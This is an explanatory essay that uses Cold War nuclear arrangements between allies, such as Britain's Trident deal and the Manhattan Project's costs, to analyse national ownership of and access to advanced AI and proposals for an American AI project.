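# Owning or borrowing a strategic technology: Cold War nuclear arrangements between allies as precedents for advanced AI

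## What it means to own a technology or to be given the use of it

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and for the next two decades its allies had to decide what to do about a weapon they lacked. Britain made its own warheads and later put them on American missiles. France built a national nuclear force. West Germany made no bombs but let the United States store American ones on its soil. Other governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI), because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading systems and those governments want to be sure of having them. Some writers on AI policy look to the Cold War for guidance, though many others argue about access to AI without mentioning nuclear weapons.

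The governments in question mostly belong to middle powers, which have substantial wealth and influence but lack the resources of the United States or China. Such a state can build the technology, borrow it from a stronger partner, or do without. It can also keep a latent capability, meaning the skills, materials and plants to build the technology quickly if it chose to. An alliance does not guarantee access. The United States let Britain into the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, but kept France out. According to the French research institute IRIS (2026), French leaders discovered that even allies do not automatically share strategic technologies.

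Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses. A country could forgo nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations, but it would be harder to forgo advanced AI only in the armed forces, because the same system may serve a hospital and an intelligence agency.

Owning a capability means holding it oneself, with the legal right and practical means to use, copy, change and keep it. Having access means having permission to use a capability that another party owns and may restrict or withdraw. In AI policy, both tend to be called sovereignty. A memo on a June 2026 workshop, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, calls the term politically potent but analytically ambiguous. It suggests that governments using the term want to be able to act on their own interests but seldom want to make everything at home.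 They are likely to combine assured access to foreign models with some domestic capacity in case that access fails.

Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, puts the weight on control: where it lies matters more than where the technology comes from, and a government that can use AI only under a single vendor's terms has merely rented it. This is a useful correction, but control is itself several things, and different parties can have them at the same time. Five questions pull them apart:

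- Who makes the object?
- Who holds it?
- Who decides on its use?
- Who maintains it?
- Who can take it away?

Neither Turobov nor the Stanford memo discusses nuclear weapons, so asking the same questions about missiles and AI models goes beyond both sources. It also requires knowing roughly what each technology consists of.

### What a bomb and an AI model need

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split further nuclei. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A bomb uses ordinary explosives to push together or compress enough material that each split causes, on average, more than one other split. The reaction then multiplies through the material in about a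 millionth of a second.

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and behaves chemically almost exactly like the rest, so a state has to enrich the uranium, using a tiny difference in weight to separate the isotopes in large and costly plants. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state makes it by leaving uranium in a reactor and then extracting the plutonium from the intensely radioactive fuel. A bomb needs only kilograms of plutonium (the Nagasaki bomb contained about six), and both materials can be stored for a long time. France stopped producing material for weapons in 1996, but *Nuclear weapons profile* (Mills, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, cites an estimate that it still has 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6 tonnes of plutonium available for weapons.

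A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists mainly of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's request to compute a reply. Developers start with random weights and run the model on huge quantities of text and other data, while software gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. They then train the model further on specific tasks.

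All this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, measured in chips, operations or electric power. It also takes data, and staff who can keep a training run going across thousands of chips. Few countries have all of these. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites figures from South Korea's science ministry showing that the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. Japan's Noetra initiative, which is developing models for robots and factories, can draw on machine data that others could not easily reproduce, but it plans to train on about 27,500 chips from the American firm Nvidia. Brookings concludes that the project will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. The American industry in turn relies on Europe, Japan and South Korea for memory chips, wafers and the machines that print circuits.

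A nuclear bomb contains its scarce ingredient, whereas the scarce chips used to train an AI model stay in the data centre. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with this file and enough computers can run the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing. The developer therefore has a choice that no bomb-maker had. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send in requests. This is called hosted access, and the developer can end it by stopping the service. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for others to download and run, which makes the model open-weight.

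Governments can restrict both who owns a technology and who is given the use of it through export controls, laws that let them forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. These controls can apply to AI chips as well as models, and Brookings notes that American rules even cover some chip-making equipment that firms build abroad with American technology.

### The five questions applied

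| | Who makes it | Who holds it | Who decides on its use | Who maintains it | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Trident submarine | Britain: submarine and warheads. United States: missiles | The Royal Navy at sea; the shared missile stock is in the US state of Georgia | The British Prime Minister | Britain: submarine and warheads. United States: missiles | The United States could end missile supply and upkeep; Britain says it could not block a launch |
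| French missile submarine | France | The French Navy | The French President | France | No foreign supplier |
| American bomb stored in Germany | United States | A US Air Force unit on a German base | The United States must release the bomb and Germany must fly it | United States: bomb. Germany: its aircraft | The United States |
| Hosted access to an American model | An American company | The company | The user, within the company's terms and American law | The company | The company or the US government, at once |
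| Downloaded open-weight model | The developer, often American or Chinese | The user | The user, within the licence | The user | Nobody can recall the copy; others can withhold new versions and chips |

British governments describe Trident as an independent deterrent, a nuclear force that its owner can use on its own decision. The claim looks sound on the question of who decides. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a UK government booklet of August 2026, states that only the Prime Minister can authorise use. An undated government question-and-answer page with the same title adds that the order to fire would be sent using British codes and equipment, and that the missiles do not use GPS, the American satellite positioning system. This is the government's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the codes. Such a position is usually called operational independence, meaning the power to decide on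 use without another state's consent, even if that state supplied the equipment.

On upkeep, the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, found the force fundamentally dependent on American acquiescence. BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* summarises a *Guardian* article which estimated that the force would last months at best without American help. A force can be independent in the first sense but still depend on another country for its upkeep, and much of the quarrel over Trident comes from using "independent" for both.

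Sources disagree even about whether Britain owns its Trident missiles. The defence minister Luke Pollard, in *Trident Missiles* (2026), told Parliament that Britain "buys title to an agreed number" of missiles in a stock that it shares with the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *The United Kingdom*, holds that Britain leases the missiles and does not own them. An older guide by the Federation of American Scientists helps to explain the disagreement. It says that Britain has title to 58 missiles but not to any particular 58, and that a missile carried on an American submarine may later be carried on a British one. Britain thus seems to have a lasting claim to a number of missiles, which is more than a renter has. This is still less than full ownership, because Britain does not keep or service the stock itself.

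The French answers are simpler. Mills finds that French companies design and build the submarines and missiles and that a state agency makes the warheads. Outside help consists of a two-way channel with the United States on nuclear safety and security and some joint work with Britain. President Macron's "forward deterrence" of March 2026 provides for joint exercises with France's neighbours and for French aircraft on allied bases, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the decision to use the weapons as still exclusively national.

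The American B61 nuclear bombs at Büchel, in western Germany, remain in American custody. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) puts their number at around 20, and Germany supplies the aircraft to carry them. According to Wikipedia's *Nuclear sharing*, American units guard the bombs in peacetime and the United States controls the arming codes. This amounts to dual-key control, meaning that a weapon can be used only if both the supplying and the hosting state act. Germany can refuse to fly, but it cannot use a bomb that the United States has not released, and it cannot stop the United States from removing the bombs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that the United States removed 130 weapons from another German base, Ramstein, between 2001 and 2005.

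A government with hosted access to an AI model has less in its possession than Germany does. It chooses what to ask, but each request runs on the supplier's computers. Turobov points out that without the weights, the government's auditors cannot properly check the model for bias or accuracy. He adds that American export controls, sanctions rules and cloud companies' terms all allow customers to be cut off. In June 2026 an American export-control order led the developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users, and the Stanford memo reports that reaction abroad centred on fear of an American "kill switch".

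Someone who downloads an open-weight model comes much closer to ownership. The user can run, alter and keep the copy, as far as the licence allows and as long as there are machines to run it on. Brookings therefore recommends such models as a fallback when access to proprietary ones fails. However, the user does not get the means of making the next model. How much that matters depends on the task, and the Stanford memo treats as largely unresolved the question of which uses need a frontier model and which can manage with one that is good enough.

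Suppliers of all these systems can refuse further help, but the refusal takes effect at very different speeds. A supplier can end hosted access the same day. On the estimate above, Britain would have some months to negotiate or find a substitute. A downloaded model would keep working as before while newer ones overtook it. For a government deciding whether to depend on a supplier, the time before a refusal takes effect may matter more than formal ownership.

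### What a precedent can do

The Trident arrangement suggests that a buyer can control the use of missiles that the seller builds and services. Could an AI contract give a buyer similar control? Ordinary hosted access does not, because the supplier's machines take part in every use. A copy of the weights on the buyer's own computers might, even if the supplier continued to provide updates.

This analogy cannot prove an outcome for AI, and it rests on a handful of cases with one supplier and, for most of the period, one main adversary. The United States has never ended the supply of Trident missiles, so the estimate of months remains untested. Judging whether an AI company's contract is safe or a French frontier model is affordable requires evidence about AI, even though Britain has patrolled with American missiles for decades and France has built its own nuclear force.

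### Chronology

- 1943: In the Quebec Agreement, the United States and Britain agree to combine their work on the atomic bomb.
- 1946: The US Atomic Energy Act bars the sharing of nuclear weapons knowledge, with Britain included.
- 1952: Britain tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1958: The United States and Britain sign the Mutual Defence Agreement on nuclear cooperation.
- 1960: France tests its first atomic bomb.
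- 1963: The Polaris Sales Agreement gives Britain American submarine missiles.
- 1968: British Polaris patrols begin. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, and recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967.
- 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a programme on the lines of the Manhattan Project for AI that would match or surpass people at all mental tasks.
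- 2025: The United States requires a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and later reverses the decision.
- 2026: In June a US export-control order bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models; the government later lifts it.

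## The Manhattan Project's cost and the proposals for an American AI project

The usual figure for the cost of the Manhattan Project, two billion dollars, is roughly right, but the exact total depends on the end date. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. Monthly figures from the same history, copied by a reader beneath Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), add up to about $1.75 billion through August 1945, the month of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and $2.19 billion through the end of 1946.

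The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* cites an original estimate of about $148 million for the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1944. The project spent $1.3 billion in those years.

Most of that came in 1944, when spending reached $939 million. The Congressional Research Service puts spending in the peak year at 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and at 1 per cent of federal spending. It gives the peak year as 1946, which looks like an error. The monthly series shows only $281 million for 1946, while $939 million is 0.4 per cent of the 1944 GDP of about $224 billion.

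### Why the factories cost more than the bomb

The breakdown below follows the Brookings figures to the end of 1945.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine and others | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
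| Other research and development | Work at other sites | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | A reserve in case graphite failed in the reactors | $27 million | 1% |

About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to produce fissile material, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Los Alamos, the laboratory that Robert Oppenheimer directed, took 4 per cent, though it dominates most popular accounts of the bomb. Physicists in several countries already understood chain reactions, but nobody had a way to make fissile material in quantity.

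No one knew which method would work, either, so the project paid for several at once. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge ($512 million) pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers. Lighter molecules pass through only slightly more easily, so the gas had to go through a long chain of stages for the difference to add up. The Y-12 plant ($478 million) sent charged uranium atoms through magnetic fields, which bend the path of the lighter ones more sharply. A smaller plant used heat. Hanford made plutonium, which offered a separate route to a bomb, and the heavy-water plants were a backup in case Hanford's design failed.

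Nearly three-quarters of the total was spent on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off purchases, and the rest was spent on running it. Wellerstein concludes that the United States was building a system for producing weapons, and that the first three bombs were only its first output. Brookings divides the cost to August 1945 by the four devices produced and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. This average is a poor guide to the cost of the next bomb, because the factories had already been built.

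Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it. Germany illustrates the second point. Wellerstein judges that German physicists were not very far behind in understanding, but that Germany never came near the industrial stage.

The workforce was largely industrial too. The project existed mostly on paper in late 1942, but by June 1944 it had 125,310 employees, only a couple of thousand of them at Los Alamos and its related sites. Turnover was high, averaging 20 per cent a month among Hanford's construction workers, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250.

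Comparing these figures with AI spending requires choosing a way to convert them. The Congressional Research Service adjusts the total for inflation and gets $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Wellerstein uses an index of labour costs and gets $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Applying the project's peak-year share of GDP to the 2025 economy gives about $122 billion for a single year. The first two figures show roughly what the same project would cost to repeat. Writers on an "AI Manhattan Project" tend to need the last, which shows the share of national output the country was willing to commit.

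### The case for an American project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the idea official backing in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It stressed partnerships with private companies but offered no specific investment strategy.

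The Congressional Research Service had compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme with energy research, and found that the older programmes had the advantages of a single concrete goal and the government as the customer. Both points are problems for the Commission's proposal, although the Service was not writing about AI. No single test like the explosion in the New Mexico desert would settle whether a system is better than people at everything, and the customers for such a system would include much of the economy.

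Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case five months earlier in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He presents it chiefly as a forecast. He expects the US government to be in charge of some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone thinks this is desirable.

He believes superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be the most powerful military technology in existence, and that a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. He therefore finds it absurd to leave command of it to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. Courts, elections and an army's refusal of illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures at AI companies, he writes, collapsed at their first test.

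Aschenbrenner also worries about theft, because a rival that copies the weights has the system, and he doubts that a start-up could keep out the Chinese intelligence services. He wants researchers to be strictly vetted, constantly monitored and made to work in secure rooms, and he wants data centres to be physically protected. He thinks the need for this security is almost enough to justify a government project by itself. His last argument is that companies in competition might hurry through the most dangerous period of development, while a project with a secure lead could give up some of it for safety, perhaps by delaying a training run for three months to find out whether the last system is under control.

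Aschenbrenner has in mind a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, similar to the Pentagon's arrangements with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He does not expect the army to employ the researchers. The developers would agree to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. He notes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, so his proposal would leave more in private hands than the nuclear precedent does.

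Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, with several countries nearly level throughout, would reject the first step of this argument and have little reason to accept the rest. Even someone who accepts the first step must also believe the government would do the job well, and Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident of this. He calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question and says hardly anyone has worked on it.

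Near the end of the chapter, he turns to allies and proposes two bargains. In the first, a small group of democracies would develop superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the weapon against each other, or against others without mutual consent. He wants Britain for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members for their industry. In the second, a much larger group, which could include non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, its members would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dual-use applications. His models for this bargain are American civil nuclear aid under Atoms for Peace, the International Atomic Energy Agency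 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The larger group would therefore give up any prospect of ownership in return for access. It is less clear what the inner group would own. Aschenbrenner argues that a coalition would provide checks on the use of superintelligence, but he also wants the computing clusters built in the United States, so the allies' contributions would end up there. The Quebec Agreement is not a reassuring model, since Congress barred nuclear sharing with Britain three years later.

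In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI looked for a workable plan for a national project, drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data-centre builders. They conclude that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee the project, though most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked did not think the government could run one well from day to day. They recommend that the department supervise at a high level and pay close attention to security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

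Harris and Harris also doubt that the government could pay for it all. The large cloud companies were expecting to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which they put at almost 20 per cent of the federal government's discretionary budget. They would let investors keep paying for AI capabilities and earn a return from models that are safe to sell, while the government would pay for the security, control and oversight that investors have little incentive to fund. This is more plausible than a fully public project. They also assert that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but their evidence on security is harder to assess because it relies heavily on anonymous interviews and the published version has long redactions.

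### What the government has done since

In November 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Energy Department, whose national laboratories grew partly out of the wartime project, to lead the effort and build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research.

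The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science. The order does not merge any companies or set AGI as a goal. The mission's director, Darío Gil, complained to FedScoop that discussion of it was "overly centric on the AI", and described AI as the newest instrument for researchers (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

In December 2025 the department signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* describes all of them as non-binding. The Genesis Mission's 26 challenges followed in February 2026 and include halving the time needed to deploy nuclear power stations and speeding up decisions on grid connections by up to 100 times. In July the department chose its first projects, nearly 300 across all 50 states, according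 to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The first year's total came to 297 in October. The department was using grander language by then, as in the title *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), but the October awards were still research grants. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put the new project awards at $159 million.

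Money has become the Genesis Mission's main difficulty. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. In November 2026 the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for the department's Genesis work. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be roughly 260 times that amount today. The department was then running on the previous year's funding levels, under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Harris and Harris had warned against letting a superintelligence project's funding be frozen in this way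 every year.

Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the Genesis Mission. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not have these funding problems. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funding for the project in February 1944, though they knew almost nothing about it.

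### What a wartime budget would buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what might happen if the government did spend on that scale. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they imagine that the US government starts a project that pools the private sector's computing resources. Its annual spending on compute would match the peak share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They put the Manhattan Project's share at 0.4 per cent, equivalent to about $122 billion a year, and Apollo's at 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. They use the higher figure in their calculation, but it covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service puts the moon programme alone at 0.4 per cent, the same as the Manhattan Project.

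Their starting point is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar of its price. The project spends $244 billion in each of three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware. A dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year, so three years of spending buy as much as 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 years would at first-year prices. All these chips then train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, and using less precise numbers, with 8 bits instead of 16, doubles the rate. Multiplied together, this gives:

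0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so this run would be nearly 6,000 times larger. Berg and Ho give a factor of 10,000, which better fits their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. Using the Manhattan Project's own 0.4 per cent would halve the result to about 6 × 10²⁸.

Berg and Ho check the answer with a second estimate. From Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the American share of the world's AI compute, they estimate that the United States already had about $99 billion worth of relevant hardware. Projecting the trend forward adds an average of about $230 billion of hardware a year, for a total equivalent to 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Running all of them for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, more than twice the first result. Berg and Ho do not show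 the arithmetic for this step. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so with the same efficiency and number format as before, 27 million of them would perform just under 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. They think this is feasible because companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. Their power figure may be too low, however, because it appears to assume that a chip working at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed also draws only 40 per cent of its full power. If the chips drew full power throughout, they would need about 18 gigawatts under the same assumptions, more than the planned gas plants could supply.

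Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict a national project, and they assume it would have money and political support. They caution that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might both prompt such a project and cut off its supply. Buying on this scale could also drive up prices. Developers need time for trial runs before they risk a very large one, and more chips do not remove that delay. With those caveats, Berg and Ho think a project could reach by the end of 2027 a scale that Epoch had otherwise considered possible by 2030.

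### What private spending leaves of the argument

Companies have since far exceeded this budget without a national project. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware reported that the four companies' planned capital spending was up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. *Fortune* and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan again to about $220 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its plan again to $195–205 billion.

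Berg and Ho's percentages imply a GDP of about $30.5 trillion. The $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in one year is 2.4 per cent of that, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Economic growth since Berg and Ho wrote will have lowered the percentage only slightly. The same sum is about what their national project would spend in three years.

The two sums do not cover exactly the same things. The companies' total includes investment outside the United States and some that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The wartime figure includes wages and electricity as well as buildings. These differences do not close the gap, because only a sixth of the $725 billion would have to be spent on AI in the United States to match the $122 billion.

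Neither number is the price of a model, because data centres last for years and are used much of the time to answer customers' requests. In Berg and Ho's first calculation, the project buys about $586 billion of hardware but needs it for only 100 days to train the model. If the chips last four years, the period over which Berg and Ho write them off, the run uses up about $40 billion of their value, not counting electricity, staff and failed experiments. An ally that wanted one good model would face a different cost again, which can't be worked out from the American total.

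A lack of private funding was a good reason for the state to build the first atomic bomb, because no company would have spent two billion dollars on a weapon with one possible customer. Investors are already paying for frontier AI, so any case for a national AI project has to rest on something they do not provide.

One option is to pool the country's computing resources under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest training project four to five times as much compute and move progress forward by about a year, even without extra money. Whether that is worth the loss of competition between developers depends largely on whether Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he is wrong, the government would be disrupting a successful industry to get the same models slightly sooner.

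The security argument for a national project is stronger, because a company pays the full cost of guarding its weights while a theft harms the whole country. But the state could improve security without owning or even directing the work, by paying for better protection or making it a condition of government contracts. Harris and Harris themselves want stronger security at the existing laboratories whether or not a national project goes ahead.

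The Manhattan Project fits poorly with the argument that a government project would put AI under public control. It answered to the President, but the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it or visiting its sites, and even the Vice President did not know of it. Aschenbrenner recognizes the problem and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials. But a project secret enough to protect its model weights from China would still be difficult for legislators to supervise, and even more difficult for the public.

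A merged project would be even harder for a foreign government to supervise. An ally that falls out with one American developer can now try another, although export controls apply to them all. After a merger, the ally would have only one American supplier, which would be under direct government control and have strong reasons not to let copies of the weights leave the country. Britain was in much the same position in 1946 and responded by building its own bomb.

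## Britain: its own warheads, American missiles

Britain began work on an atomic bomb before the United States did. In the spring of 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. Most scientists had assumed it would need tons. A committee of senior scientists, known as MAUD, reported in July 1941 that Britain might have such a weapon by the end of 1943. By September Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted the committee's advice to go ahead. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, counts this as the first decision by any state to acquire an atomic bomb.

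Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, opposed leaving the uranium plant to the Americans. He argued that whoever had such a plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and said that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy".

In October 1941 President Roosevelt proposed that Britain and the United States coordinate their atomic research or even run it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December, and the British, who thought they were ahead in the science, showed little interest. They were never again in such a strong bargaining position. The British project, code-named Tube Alloys, could not get the steel or skilled workers even for a pilot plant, and officials estimated that a full programme would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that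 Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By then the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, thought his country was doing 90 per cent of the work and had little reason to share it. Over the following winter the Americans cut off the exchange of information.

### What the wartime agreements promised

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the quarrel at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) has five clauses:

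- Neither country will use the bomb against the other.
- Neither will use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither will give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
- Because the United States carries the heavier burden of production, Britain will accept whatever terms the President considers fair on post-war industrial and commercial uses.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, will agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement.

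The last clause also set the rules on information. Scientists working on the same research in the two countries were to exchange everything. The committee would approve special arrangements for sharing information on the design and operation of large plants case by case, and only where they helped to finish the bomb quickly. About four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to such plants, so the exception covered most of what Britain would later need to know. British scientists did important work at Los Alamos, where four of them led groups. But the Americans gave the joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal no data from the plutonium reactors at Hanford and nothing on the chemistry of plutonium.

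Britain used its right of consent once. In July 1945, at the request of American officials, the British government formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and Churchill confirmed this to President Truman at the Potsdam Conference. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, criticizes historians for seldom examining this consent. A. J. P. Taylor, for example, treated the decision as purely American. The Americans took the clause seriously enough to ask, but Churchill never tested whether they would have accepted a refusal.

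Because of the rule on third parties, Britain broke a promise to France. It had secretly agreed to share nuclear information with the French after the war in return for the use of French reactor patents, but the United States and Canada found out in 1944 and objected.

On paper, Britain got its best terms in September 1944, when Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York. The two men signed a memorandum, quoted by the State Department official Gordon Arneson, under which "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so the United States could not properly end the arrangement alone. But Roosevelt told almost nobody about it, and after his death in April 1945 American officials could not find their copy. The British sent them a photocopy, which General Groves suspected was not genuine.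 The original turned up many years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because a clerk had thought the code name "Tube Alloys" referred to naval guns or boiler tubes.

Churchill had been nearly as secretive at home. Hansard (1954), the record of Parliament's debates, records that he told the Commons in April 1954 that he had addressed a telegram to the War Cabinet, but that the words "Tube Alloys" might have been lost from it in transmission. Herbert Morrison, who had served with him in the War Cabinet, replied, citing the Cabinet Office, that nobody had told the War Cabinet about the 1943 agreement.

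### How Congress ended the partnership without knowing of it

Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, met Truman and the Canadian prime minister that November. The three leaders signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Attlee believed the memorandum entitled Britain to American help with its planned reactors, since Britain had given up its own work during the war for the joint project. Truman answered that he had agreed to share basic science and that nobody had told him he was promising plans for a plutonium reactor.

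Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* gives the American reasons for refusing. The United Nations had begun talks on putting atomic energy under international control, and the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, so a new private deal would have become public at an awkward time. American officials were also uneasy about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, where they benefited, but much less readily where Britain stood to benefit. The talks in the Combined Policy Committee broke down in April 1946.

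Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law to transfer the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission. Senator Brien McMahon's bill at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Then in February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and a court later sent Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, to prison for his part in it. Congress changed the title of the bill's section on information from "Dissemination" to "Control". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, in August 1946. It covered civil as well as military information, made no exception for Britain, and allowed the death penalty for passing on "restricted data".

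Most members of Congress did not know they were breaking a promise to Britain. The Quebec and Hyde Park documents were secret agreements between two leaders, and the Senate had never voted on either. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the new commission for Congress, learned of the Quebec agreement only in May 1947. Its reaction suggests that earlier disclosure would not have saved the partnership. Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were dismayed to find that the United States needed British consent to use its own bomb, and they pressed the government to remove the clause.

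### The decision to build a British bomb

On 25 October 1946 Attlee's ministers discussed building a plant to enrich uranium. According to a chronology published by the British Academy, Hugh Dalton, who ran the Treasury, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that a recovering economy could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, insisted that Britain had to have the bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he won. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers, not including Dalton or Cripps, met in secret and authorised work on atomic weapons.

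Bevin's phrase has become the standard explanation of the British bomb. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) traces it to Michael Perrin, a wartime and post-war atomic official, who recalled it on a BBC programme in 1982. Brown places it at the January meeting instead of the October one. He also quotes a drier argument from Bevin, that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The first remark plainly shows national pride, while the second is close to Cherwell's earlier point about being at a neighbour's mercy.

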